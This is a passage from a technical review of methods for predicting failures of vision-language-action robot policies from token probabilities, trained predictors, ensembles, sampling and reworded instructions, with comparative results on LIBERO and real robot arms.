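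Applying this comparison to OpenVLA's windowed entropy would show how much of the 0.699 is real. The near-chance results in *SAFE* can't show this either, because they come from single-step scores and running sums, not a window of several seconds.

### Brief spikes or sustained uncertainty?

Evidence from robot navigation appears to contradict the idea that failures show up as brief spikes in entropy. *AdaNav* (Ding, Wei et al., 2025) studied agents that follow written directions through buildings by turning, moving forward and stopping, and plotted the average entropy of the tokens generated at each step. Entropy stayed high in failed attempts, especially in the later steps, and was low on average in successful ones. Peak entropy was similar in both groups, and many successful attempts had short spikes.

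Ding and colleagues used the running average of entropy to decide when the agent should stop and reason in words before acting. On one navigation benchmark, the base model succeeded in 37.0% of attempts. Reasoning at random moments raised this to 39.5%, and reasoning at moments chosen by the entropy rule raised it to 42.5%. Further training brought it to 47.7%. The gain over random timing suggests that entropy carries some information about when the agent is in difficulty, but they don't report an AUROC for predicting failure.

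The disagreement with Tang and colleagues is mostly about what "brief" means. On LIBERO-10, the AUROC of their windowed score rose quickly as $w$ grew from 10 to 50 steps, then stayed level up to about 90. Windows of 50 to 90 steps cover 2.5 to 4.5 seconds of movement, and a short spike barely changes the mean over a window that long. Three steps at 1.5 nats above normal raise a 70-step mean by only 0.06 nats, while a 0.3-nat rise that lasts the whole window raises it by 0.3. Tang and colleagues' best score therefore detects uncertainty that lasts for several seconds, as Ding and colleagues' does.

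Task length explains why a running average can work in one setting and fail in the other. The navigation attempts lasted 55 steps on average, so if entropy is high for 20 of them, the average over the attempt rises by 36% of the increase in those steps. In a 520-step LIBERO-10 failure, a 70-step stretch of high entropy raises the average by only 13% of the increase.

Two methods that don't measure token entropy also use windows. Lee and Har average their disagreement score over recent action chunks to pick out persistent disagreement. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* found that moderate windows worked better than small ones in its trained detector, and that the best length for pi0 matched the policy's replanning interval.

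A long window may also work because it is well suited to detecting the long aftermath of a mistake, which is less useful.

Even if the signal appears early enough, waiting for the window to fill leaves less time to act on it. The 93-step window chosen for LIBERO-Spatial takes almost five seconds to fill, and half of OpenVLA-OFT's successful rollouts on that suite finished within about 104 steps. A monitor with that window would give its first full reading when many rollouts were nearly finished. On short tasks, a shorter window with a somewhat lower AUROC may therefore be better.

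## Training a small predictor on the sequence of token probabilities

Static scores such as mean entropy weight every token equally and treat higher entropy as worse. However, uncertainty about the gripper matters most during a grasp, and the policy's entropy is low when the robot is frozen. A trained predictor learns these relationships from examples. Engineers record the token probabilities from many rollouts, note which rollouts failed, and train a small network to recognise the patterns that precede failure. The network runs beside the policy and outputs a warning signal at each step. Some of the networks described below have under a million parameters, compared with OpenVLA's 7 billion.

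### What the labels cost

Training the predictor requires examples of failed rollouts. Lee and Har point out that collecting a large and varied set of failures is expensive and potentially unsafe, and that the set may still miss failures that arise under new conditions. Collecting failures also takes more rollouts as policies improve. OpenVLA fails about half of its LIBERO-10 rollouts, so collecting 100 failures takes about 200 rollouts. Bu and colleagues' UniVLA fails 2.8% of its LIBERO-Spatial rollouts, so collecting 100 failures would take about 3,600.

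Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested how few failed rollouts the detector needs by removing some from the training set and evaluating the detector on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks.

| Failed rollouts kept | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.829 | 0.097 |
| 60% | 0.795 | 0.101 |
| 30% | 0.770 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 0.135 |

They label this test pi0-FAST, but the top row is identical to their result for pi0 with internal features, so the test probably doesn't involve token probabilities. If the policy was pi0, which failed 18% of its rollouts, the 210 training rollouts contained about 37 failures, and the detector still worked well with about 11 failures but not with four.

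A rollout label records only whether the attempt succeeded. A simulator can generate it automatically, and a person can assign it to a real-robot rollout in a few seconds. But if a bottle slips at step 300 of a 520-step rollout, a detector trained to predict the final outcome at every step learns from 299 normal steps marked as failure. Labeling each step separately avoids this, but someone has to inspect the recording frame by frame.

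In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) tried to get the benefit of step labels with less labelling. They first trained a detector on crude signs of trouble in the robot's actions, such as sudden changes or almost no movement. They then labelled the steps of only 15% of the rollouts, choosing those where the detector was least certain. Their detectors use the policy's internal features, not its token probabilities.

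On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, Ma and colleagues' method identified failing steps with an AUROC of 0.905 for pi0 and 0.858 for pi0-FAST, compared with 0.766 and 0.819 for the best detector trained on rollout labels. For OpenVLA, its AUROC was 0.665, slightly below the 0.677 of a detector trained on rollout labels. Ma and colleagues suggest that the method suits OpenVLA less well because OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, which leaves no overlapping predictions to compare.

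### INSIGHT: learning when to ask for help

Karli and colleagues trained INSIGHT on the token probabilities of pi0-FAST. They first adapted the policy to an xArm7 robot arm in a toy kitchen, using demonstrations of 17 tasks. They then collected three sets of rollouts:

- 160 familiar rollouts, spread evenly over four tasks such as lifting a carrot and putting corn in a pot, with four starting configurations per task.
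- 469 shifted rollouts of the same four tasks, with objects in new positions or orientations and some objects the policy had not seen.
- 500 simulated rollouts from a different pi0-FAST checkpoint, trained on LIBERO.

At each step, INSIGHT computes four numbers for every token in the predicted chunk: the entropy, the negative log-probability of the selected token, and two uncertainty estimates derived from the logits, which the next section explains. A small transformer takes these numbers for all the step's tokens and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether the robot needs help.

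Karli and colleagues trained one version on step labels and another on rollout labels. With rollout labels, nobody marks where the trouble was, so the network scores every step and combines the scores into one prediction for the rollout:

$$\tilde{\ell} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\sum_t e^{\lambda \ell_t}, \qquad \lambda = 6$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the score of step $t$ before it is converted to a probability. With $\lambda = 6$, the combined score is close to the highest step score. If three steps score 0, 0 and 2, the combined score is almost exactly 2, while their mean is 0.67. One high-scoring step is therefore enough to predict a failed rollout.

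Karli and colleagues describe INSIGHT as modelling how uncertainty evolves over time, but the network processes each step separately and keeps no information from earlier steps. Its input sequence is the tokens within one chunk, which FAST orders from the overall shape of the movement to its finer details, not from earlier to later. The network improves on a single average by learning how much each position and feature matters.

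### INSIGHT's results

The table shows results from ten-fold cross-validation, in which the model trains on nine tenths of the data and predicts the rest, ten times, with a different tenth held out each time. Precision is the share of help requests that are correct according to the labels. Recall is the share of steps or rollouts needing help that the model flags. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

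| Test | Training labels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of familiar rollouts | Step | 0.887 | 0.800 | 0.784 | 0.782 |
| Steps of familiar rollouts | Rollout | 0.762 | 0.853 | 0.185 | 0.288 |
| Steps of shifted rollouts | Step | 0.686 | 0.728 | 0.427 | 0.532 |
| Steps of shifted rollouts | Rollout | 0.592 | 0.705 | 0.096 | 0.167 |
| Outcomes of familiar rollouts | Step | 0.756 | 0.642 | 0.957 | 0.752 |
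| Outcomes of familiar rollouts | Rollout | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.733 | 0.751 |

The reported precision and recall imply that about 28% of the familiar steps needed help, so always predicting that no help is needed would give an accuracy of about 0.72. The predictor trained on step labels is clearly better, at 0.887, while the one trained on rollout labels is only slightly better, at 0.762. On the shifted rollouts, about 43% of steps needed help, so the same baseline would score 0.57, and the step-trained predictor scored 0.69.

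The familiar results may also be optimistic. The four tasks had four starting configurations each, and each of these 16 combinations had ten rollouts, so rollouts from the same combination probably appeared in both the training and test data.

The recall of 0.185 is very low because the loss for rollout labels rewards the model for finding one bad step in a failed rollout, not all of them. The model still detected 73% of the failed rollouts. It triggered an average of 1.6 help requests per failed rollout, compared with 7.1 for the step-trained model.

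The step-trained model's requests also came earlier in failed rollouts, at step 5.6 on average compared with step 7.9. But it interrupted successful rollouts more often, with 0.71 requests per rollout compared with 0.12. Rollouts lasted about 15 steps whether or not they succeeded, so length doesn't explain the difference between successes and failures here.

The step labels depend on an annotator's judgement of whether each action helps with the task, which Karli and colleagues acknowledge is subjective and potentially noisy. For example, a hand that pauses above a carrot could be hesitating or lining up a grasp. The F1 of 0.782 measures how well the model reproduces the annotator's labels, not whether a person stepping in at the flagged steps would have saved the rollout.

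### Does a trained predictor transfer?

Karli and colleagues tested their models trained on real-robot data on the simulated rollouts without retraining, and scored the predictions against rollout outcomes. The model trained on step labels from all 629 real rollouts had an accuracy of 0.820 and an F1 of 0.748. The model trained on only the 160 familiar rollouts had an accuracy of 0.738 and an F1 of 0.512. A model trained on outcomes from the simulator reached 0.936 and 0.918. Always predicting success would give an accuracy of about 0.58.

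This result is encouraging because the tasks, the robot and the policy's weights all changed. But both checkpoints use the FAST tokenizer, so their entropies are on a similar scale, and the result doesn't show that INSIGHT would work on OpenVLA. Failed LIBERO episodes also run to the step limit, so a model that can request help at any step has more chances to flag them.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues got a worse result when they transferred a predictor in the other direction, from simulation to a real robot. They trained it on OpenVLA's LIBERO-10 rollouts and applied it to OpenVLA on the WidowX arm, where its AUROC was 0.537. A predictor of the same type trained on WidowX rollouts reached 0.730. They conclude that these predictors generalise to new tasks within one environment but not across environments, robots or ways of encoding actions.

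### Scoring a forecast that changes over time

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' own method, Temporal-Difference Q-based Calibration (TDQC), uses only rollout labels but aims for a well-calibrated success probability at every step. To measure this, they extend the Brier score to sequences. Let $h_t$ be everything observed up to step $t$, $f(h_t)$ the predicted probability of success, and $Y$ the final outcome, 1 or 0. The sequential Brier score at step $t$ is

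$$\text{BS}_{\text{seq}}(f, t) = \mathbb{E}\left[(f(h_t) - Y)^2\right]$$

This is the ordinary Brier score computed separately for each step, so plotting the scores shows whether the forecast improves as the robot works.

The expected score is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability of success given $h_t$, just as the best constant forecast equals the success rate.

This probability is a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. A policy's value function is the total future reward expected from following that policy. If the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability of success. The forecast with the lowest sequential Brier score is therefore the policy's value function, so methods for estimating value functions can also calibrate a robot's confidence.

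The value depends on both the policy and the situation. The same half-finished grasp might have a value of 0.9 for a good policy and 0.3 for a poor one. The value also depends on what the predictor can observe. If its only input is token probabilities, the predictor can at best learn the success rate among rollouts with similar probabilities. It therefore cannot detect a missed grasp that leaves those probabilities unchanged, however it is trained.

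### Temporal-difference training on a four-step rollout

The simplest way to train the predictor is to push its forecast at every step towards the final outcome. *SAFE* trains its recurrent detector this way, with a cross-entropy loss. Temporal-difference (TD) training instead pushes each forecast towards the next one, and only the last forecast towards the outcome $y$:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(f(h_t) - f^-(h_{t+1})\right)^2 + \left(f(h_T) - y\right)^2$$

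Here $f^-$ is a copy of the network that is updated only occasionally, because training is unstable when the targets change every time the network does.

Suppose a robot misses a bowl and the rollout fails, so $y = 0$. The table compares the TD errors with the squared errors from training every forecast on the outcome.

| Step | What happens | Forecast of success | TD target | TD error | Error against the outcome |
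|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hand approaches the bowl | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.3600 |
| 2 | The hand is above the bowl | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.4900 |
| 3 | The gripper closes beside the bowl | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.2025 | 0.4225 |
| 4 | The empty gripper rises | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |

Training on the outcome penalises the forecast for step 2 most, although the robot was doing well then. TD training barely changes the forecasts for the first two steps and lowers the forecast for step 3, when the grasp went wrong.

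The forecast for step 3 settles above 0.20 because the grasp works in some of the rollouts that pass through the same situation. If the grasp misses in 40% of them, leading to a forecast of 0.20, and works in the rest, leading to 0.90, the forecast for step 3 settles near 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.62. The forecast for step 2 then moves towards that value, so earlier forecasts come to reflect the risk of a missed grasp as training continues.

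With unlimited data, both methods would produce the same forecasts. With a few hundred rollouts, the final outcome is a noisy target for an early step because it also depends on everything that happens later. TD training reduces this noise by averaging over what tends to follow, but it can spread errors from later forecasts to earlier ones. It adds little computation. Training the predictor on OpenVLA's token probabilities took 97 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 73 seconds for cross-entropy.

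### What token probabilities can predict

For OpenVLA, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues gave the predictor the ten highest probabilities for each of the seven dimensions, or 70 numbers per step. A recurrent network, which carries memory between steps, makes a forecast from them. The input omits which bins the probabilities belong to, so the predictor still can't distinguish a choice between far left and far right from a choice between neighbouring bins. For pi0-FAST and the FAST-based UniVLA, they used the model's outputs for each FAST token.

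The table gives AUROCs on unseen tasks, using the same 21 task splits and length cut-off as the static-score tests. The last column gives the best AUROC among five detectors that use internal features, some of them trained with TD.

| Policy and setting | Token probabilities, TD | Token probabilities, cross-entropy | Best internal-feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.695 |
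| pi0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.834 | 0.825 | 0.859 |
| UniVLA with FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.702 | 0.544 | 0.697 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX arm | 0.730 | 0.671 | 0.832 |
| pi0-FAST, Franka arm | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.684 |

The LIBERO results show that predictors trained on outcomes can predict failure from token probabilities, contrary to the conclusion in *SAFE* that these probabilities were not enough. On OpenVLA, the best static score reached 0.558 in the same tests, so training added about 0.17, and token probabilities did at least as well as internal features. This matters for a policy that a company offers only through an online interface, which might return token probabilities but not internal features.

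Most of that gain comes from training a predictor, not from the TD loss. On OpenVLA and pi0-FAST in LIBERO, TD beats cross-entropy by less than 0.01, while the results vary by 0.04 to 0.10 between splits. The larger gap for UniVLA is also uncertain, because its results vary by about 0.12 between splits and fewer than 10% of its rollouts failed.

TD helps more with the quality of the probabilities. On the WidowX arm, it lowered the Brier score on unseen tasks from 0.344 with cross-entropy to 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the success rate would score about 0.25, so only the TD version was better than a constant. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the score fell only from 0.206 to 0.197. For UniVLA, TD lowered the score from 0.152 to 0.107, which is still worse than the roughly 0.085 a constant forecast would score.

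In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) reran TD training on internal features and also got mixed results. On OpenVLA's unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, TD training raised the AUROC of a recurrent detector from 0.559 to 0.576 but lowered that of a simpler network without memory from 0.679 to 0.528. They didn't test token probabilities, so the main TDQC result still rests on one study.

### What the predictor seems to learn

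In one example from Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, OpenVLA had to put two items in a basket. The trained predictor's estimate of failure risk rose around step 140, when the robot got stuck while dropping the alphabet soup. The estimate fell after the robot recovered around step 275, then rose again at step 336 as the robot reached for the tomato sauce. The rollout succeeded. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also report that all their trained methods reliably detect a robot that is stuck or rocking slowly back and forth. A network with memory can learn to associate unchanging probabilities with failure.

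The predictor's improvement over a static score could come from its more detailed input at each step, its memory of earlier steps or its training on labels, but no experiment separates these effects. INSIGHT did well without the memory, which suggests that the detailed input and the labels account for much of the improvement.

The forecasts also improved the robot's choices. On three unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues sampled ten actions from OpenVLA at each step, used the simulator to see where each would lead, and chose the one with the best forecast. Success reached 55% with the TD-trained predictor and 50% with the cross-entropy version, both above the unmodified policy. Searching only when the forecast was poor cut the extra computation by almost half and lowered success slightly. A real robot can't try ten actions before choosing one, so it would need an accurate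 model of its surroundings to use this method.

### Cheaper and richer alternatives

The robot's commands may contain much of the same information as the token probabilities. ActProbe doesn't use probabilities, only the size of the commands, how much consecutive predictions disagree, the elapsed time and the task instruction. On OpenVLA's unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.738 over the first quarter of each rollout, similar to the 0.727 for token probabilities.

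The two numbers come from different tests, and ActProbe's may be inflated. If the quarter is a quarter of each rollout's own length, it covers 130 steps of a 520-step failure but only about 70 steps of a typical success. The probe also receives the elapsed time as an input, so it could be separating failures from successes partly by their length. A fair comparison would train both kinds of predictor on the same rollouts with the same cut-off.

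The main comparison between token probabilities and a confidence score that accounts for the current step has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues tested their VLAConf score, which uses internal features, on OpenVLA-OFT halfway through the rollouts and averaged the results over three LIBERO suites.

| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.092 | 0.176 |
| VLAConf without the step number | 0.066 | 0.166 |
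| VLAConf | 0.119 | 0.107 |

VLAConf has a much better Brier score than token probabilities, although its ECE is worse. Almost all of the Brier score gain disappears when the step number is removed. The halfway point of a failed rollout comes at a later step than that of a successful one, so the step number can reveal the outcome. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these results are retrospective. They also fitted VLAConf's probabilities to labelled rollouts but didn't train a predictor on the token probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show which source of information is better.

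### Why the advantage shrinks on real robots

On the WidowX arm, the TD-trained predictor scored as well on token probabilities as it had in simulation, but the best detector using internal features scored 0.10 higher. On the Franka arm, the predictor using token probabilities scored only 0.574, and results varied by 0.09 between splits. The Franka score was low even though that predictor was trained on 450 rollouts, compared with 210 for the LIBERO predictors.

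Real cameras, contact, delays and the variety of the Franka tasks may explain part of the drop. The balance of the Franka dataset may also contribute, because every task has as many failures as successes and a predictor gains nothing by recognising a hard task. On LIBERO-10, success rates can differ between tasks, so recognising hard tasks could raise the pooled AUROC.

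## Estimating model ignorance with ensembles, dropout and reworded instructions

A trained predictor makes better use of a policy's token probabilities, but those probabilities still come from one pass through one model. If the policy gives a wrong movement a probability of 0.95, that number alone can't show that the policy never learned the right one. Disagreement among several predictions for the same moment might show it. These predictions can come from separately trained models, altered copies of one model, repeated samples or reworded instructions, though only some of these methods measure what the model hasn't learned.

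### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017. Engineers train the same network several times from different random starting weights, run every copy on each input and measure how much the predictions differ, for example with the mutual information described earlier.

In an autoregressive VLA, the probabilities for the fourth token depend on the first three. If one copy of the model moves left and another moves right, their fourth tokens belong to different movements and can't be compared. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) avoids this problem in language models that write code by having every model compute its probabilities for the same finished sequence. With OpenVLA, the policy that controls the robot would choose the seven tokens and the other copies would score them. Each copy can score all seven in a single pass, which is faster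 than generating them one by one.

Memory is still an obstacle to running ensembles. At two bytes per parameter, OpenVLA's 7 billion parameters take up 14 GB, so a consumer graphics card with 24 GB can hold only one copy. Ensembles are also slow. On hardware that runs one copy six times a second, five copies run in turn would produce 1.2 predictions a second. Tang and colleagues say ensembles and Bayesian methods are often impractical for large VLAs. Keller and colleagues add that each extra policy needs its own pre-training, and more fine-tuning every time the main policy is updated.

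Agreement between the copies can also be misleading. Keller and colleagues note that ensemble members often converge to similar functions, and that their disagreement can reflect noise in the data more than gaps in it. For example, if the demonstrations teach a policy to continue to the plate whenever the gripper has closed, five copies trained on them could all learn this shortcut. They would then agree on moving to the plate even after a missed grasp.

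### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on after training, run the network many times on the same input and use the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Each run uses a different subset of units, so the method imitates an ensemble but stores only one set of weights.

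Dropout uses less memory than an ensemble but saves little time, since ten dropout runs take about as much computation as running ten models. The larger problem is that the method assumes a network trained with dropout, which Lee and Har point out limits its use on pretrained VLAs. A network trained without dropout has never had to work with missing units, so removing them may make its outputs vary even on a familiar scene.

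One possible workaround is to freeze the main network, add dropout only to the small set of weights trained for a new robot, and keep dropout on during control. No published study appears to have tried this on an autoregressive VLA or measured how well any form of dropout predicts such a model's failures.

### Cheaper copies of one model

An ensemble uses much of its memory to store duplicate weights that hardly differ. Low-rank adapters avoid this by adding a product of two thin matrices to a large frozen weight matrix, so several adapters can share one copy of the model. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* trained several adapters on one language model and computed the mutual information at each token. The adapters agreed on routine parts of the code, such as brackets and indentation, so most of the disagreement came from the tokens that mattered. Adapters on a robot model may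 similarly agree when the arm moves through free air and disagree at a grasp, but the study covered only code.

Lee and Har skip the training altogether. They add random low-rank changes to a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d_{\text{in}}$ columns:

$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\, A^{(k)} \left(B^{(k)}\right)^{\top}$$

The entries of $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the change. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, a rank-64 change takes about 262,000 extra numbers per altered copy instead of 4.2 million. Lee and Har run the original pi0.5 and four altered copies from the same starting noise, and average the variance of the five predicted action chunks over all steps and dimensions. They keep each copy's random changes fixed for the whole rollout, and the robot always executes the original model's action.

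On average, the altered copies detected failures better than repeated sampling, as an earlier section reported. The gain was large on LIBERO-Object with moved objects, where sampling did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.484, and the altered copies had 0.640. On LIBERO-Spatial with moved objects, the two methods were close, at 0.943 for sampling and 0.961 for the altered copies. The altered copies raised alarms later on average on both suites, but each method's average covers only the failures it caught.

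If $\sigma$, the size of the changes, is too small, the copies all give the same action, and if it is too large, the changes break the policy. Lee and Har used 0.6 for pi0.5, and another model would need its own value. While studying the choice of $\sigma$, they also applied the method to OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions. It gives the same action every time for the same input, so repeated sampling would show no spread.

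Varying only the last layer takes even less computation. A Laplace approximation centres a bell curve on that layer's trained weights, narrow where the data pin a weight down and wide where they don't, and then draws several sets of weights from it. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) did this for pi0.5 with 16 draws, and made the instruction for a bowl-stacking task less and less specific. The uncertainty stayed mostly flat with the ordinary last layer, but generally rose when the layer also received averaged features from the two cameras and the instruction. Copies that differ only in the last layer share any error in how the earlier layers represent the scene or the instruction.

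### Disagreement between two flow-matching policies

The closest test of a real ensemble on robots comes from Römer and colleagues. They took one pretrained policy and fine-tuned it twice on the same data in a different random order. Their flow-matching policies follow a learned velocity at each of ten refinement steps. They measure disagreement as follows:

1. Start from random noise and let policy 1 turn it into an action chunk.
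2. At each of the ten steps, compute the velocity that policy 2 would give at the same point.
3. Square the difference between the two velocities and multiply it by $s/(1-s)$, where $s$ runs from 0 to 0.9. This gives the last steps the most weight.
4. Add up the results, repeat with the roles of the policies swapped, and average over a small batch of noise samples.

Römer and colleagues show that, under some conditions, the sum approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The average divergence between pairs of models is approximately an upper bound on the mutual information. A token policy wouldn't need this derivation, because software can compute the divergence directly from two lists of token probabilities.

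When the method was tested as an alarm, the thresholds came from 20 successful rollouts per task, or 10 on the real robot, and no failures. Disagreement had a balanced accuracy of 0.72 averaged over a simulated pushing task, LIBERO-Plus and three real tasks with unfamiliar objects in the background. The best alternative, which learns what familiar observations look like, had 0.64. Most of the advantage came from fewer false alarms, as disagreement left 81% of successful rollouts unflagged, compared with 58% for the alternative. An unfamiliar piece of fruit on the table makes the scene new, but the two policies may still agree on how to handle the bowl.

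They also measured the cost on the real robot:

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Prediction time compared with the policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Four policies | 0.78 | 2.48 times |
| Two policies | 0.73 | 1.53 times |
| Two policies, one noise sample and one step | 0.70 | 1.19 times |
| One policy and a copy with random noise added to its weights | 0.68 | 1.17 times |

The method in the last row needs no second training run and is only five points worse than two full policies. But the policies in this study have 0.55 billion to 6 billion parameters, and none of them outputs action tokens. Both ensemble members also start from the same pretrained model, so they may share any gaps in its knowledge.

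Keller and colleagues asked whether the second policy is needed at all. Their method compares the current observation with the training demonstrations, using the features that the policy already computes. Let the vector $\mathbf{q}$ hold the similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the current observation and each observation from the demonstrations. Let the matrix $S$ hold the similarities among the demonstration observations themselves. The score is

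$$u = 1 - \mathbf{q}^{\top} (S + \lambda I)^{-1} \mathbf{q}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. The score is close to 1 far from every demonstration and falls towards 0 near a demonstration. On SmolVLA, it did about as well as a two-policy ensemble at ranking tasks by failure rate and choosing which demonstrations to collect, and was up to about 50 times faster to compute.

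Keller and colleagues' method works only if the features keep unfamiliar scenes apart from familiar ones, and the policy's training doesn't enforce this. *SAFE* provides a rough indication for OpenVLA. A score that compared the distance to features from successful and failed rollouts had an AUROC of 0.69 on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks. Unlike Keller and colleagues' method, that score needed labelled failures.

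### Sampling one model ten times

Sampling requires only one model. OpenVLA normally picks the most probable token, so its software has to draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. *SAFE* drew ten actions at every step and tested several measures of their spread. These included total variance, which sums the variances of all seven action dimensions, and cluster entropy, which groups similar actions and computes the entropy of the group sizes.

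Each cell gives the AUROC on seen and then unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, with the same cut-off for rollout length as the static token scores.

| Score | OpenVLA | pi0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy (one sample) | 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.59 |
| Total variance | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Variance of position only | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 0.80 |
| Variance of rotation only | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.77 |
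| Variance of gripper only | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.74 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.81 |

Sampling is clearly better than token entropy, but it doesn't measure the model's ignorance. All ten actions come from the same fixed model, so drawing more samples only estimates its distribution more accurately. The samples can disagree even when the policy has correctly learned two routes around a bottle, with about five going each way. If the policy gives a wrong movement a probability of 0.99, all ten samples will usually contain the same mistake.

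Ten samples also give a coarse picture. They will all miss an alternative with a probability of 5% in 60% of cases.

One likely reason for the improvement is that sampling measures how far apart the sampled movements are, which token entropy ignores. This probably matters most for pi0-FAST, because two different FAST tokens can decode to nearly the same movement.

The explanation fits OpenVLA less well. Its total variance has almost the same AUROC as the variance of the gripper alone, while the AUROCs for position and rotation are much closer to chance. The gripper command jumps between two extremes, so it probably dominates the sum. If the gripper opens with probability $p$ and otherwise closes, its variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the distance between the two commands adds no information beyond the probabilities.

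The advantage for OpenVLA may therefore come from giving the gripper most of the weight. That would fit Tang and colleagues' tuned score, in which the gripper has the maximum weight on every suite. If so, an engineer could compute $p(1-p)$ from the gripper token in a single pass and skip the sampling. The result might differ a little, because the ten samples also include gripper probabilities for movements that the robot didn't choose. *SAFE* doesn't report this single-pass score.

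*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also compared ten samples per step on OpenVLA and LIBERO-10. Cluster entropy had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 on unseen tasks, but in the earlier calculation, longer failures alone could produce about that score. EigenScore, which measures how much the model's internal representations of the samples vary, reached 0.67, well above the study's static token scores but far below its trained detector.

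Generating ten samples made pi0-FAST 2.21 times slower and pi0 1.52 times slower on one graphics card, even when the samples were processed in parallel. *SAFE*'s trained detectors added less than a millisecond. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* left the sampling methods out of its real-robot tests because of their overhead.

pi0-FAST has a cheaper alternative. It predicts a chunk of actions and then predicts again before the chunk runs out, so consecutive chunks overlap. *SAFE* measured how much the overlapping parts differ, using one sample per step, and got AUROCs of 0.85 on seen tasks and 0.81 on unseen ones. That is at least as good as any of the ten-sample scores in the table and requires no extra predictions. The standard OpenVLA can't use this score, because it outputs one action at a time.

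### Reworded instructions

Zollo and Zemel change the input instead of the model. For each task, they had GPT-4o-mini write 20 versions of the instruction with the same meaning. One version changed "pick up the black bowl" to "lift the black bowl" and "place it on the plate" to "set it on the plate". They ran the policy on the first image with each wording, computed the average token probability each time and averaged the 20 results. The robot still followed the original instruction.

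The constant forecast in the last column always predicts the suite's success rate.

| Policy and suite | ECE, original wording | ECE, average of 20 | Brier, original wording | Brier, average of 20 | Brier, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
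| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

OpenVLA's ECE fell by 23% to 40%, while the other three models' ECE barely changed. OpenVLA still improved when Zollo and Zemel generated the rewordings with two other prompts, and the improvement generally grew as they increased the number of rewordings from one to 20.

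OpenVLA seems to have been less confident with the reworded instructions than with the original, which it had seen in training. This would be a simpler explanation for the gain in calibration than the one Zollo and Zemel give, which is that averaging cancels the noise from word choice. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA succeeded in 82.8% of rollouts and had an ECE of 0.088 before the averaging, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.92. After the averaging, the ECE was 0.053, so the average confidence can't have been above 0.88, and cancelling random noise wouldn't have lowered it.

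The drop in overall confidence is enough to explain the change in Brier scores too. On this suite, a constant forecast of 0.92 would score about 0.150 and a constant forecast of 0.88 about 0.145, which match the reported scores before and after rewording. The match is almost as close on LIBERO-Goal. The method therefore seems to correct some of OpenVLA's overconfidence without helping much to predict which rollouts will fail. Platt scaling does the same with a few labelled rollouts. The rewordings need no labels, which could help on a new task, but they lowered confidence here, and an underconfident policy would need it raised.

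#### Averaging confidence and measuring disagreement

Zollo and Zemel also compared the first action under each rewording with the action under the original instruction, for OpenVLA.

| Suite | Same token, average over six motion dimensions | All six motion tokens the same | All six within one bin | Same gripper command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 49.6% | 13.4% | 16.3% | 99.9% |
| Object | 65.2% | 42.7% | 45.7% | 99.2% |
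| Goal | 51.8% | 10.4% | 13.3% | 100.0% |

The third and fourth columns are close, so when two wordings gave different actions, the actions usually differed by more than one bin on at least one axis. But the movements were still similar. On LIBERO-Spatial, the average difference per axis was 0.045 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about six bins. At 0.16 mm per bin, as in the earlier example, that is just under 1 mm.

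Average confidence across wordings does not measure how much their predictions disagree. Suppose one wording gives "left" a probability of 0.95 and another gives "right" a probability of 0.95. The average confidence is 0.95, the same as if both had chosen left, although the mutual information between wording and predicted action is 0.49 nats.

To fix this, the method could use each wording to get the model's probability for the action the robot will execute, then average those probabilities. If that action is "left", the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the average falls to 0.50. The method would still need one pass per wording, and there seems to be no published test of it on an autoregressive VLA.

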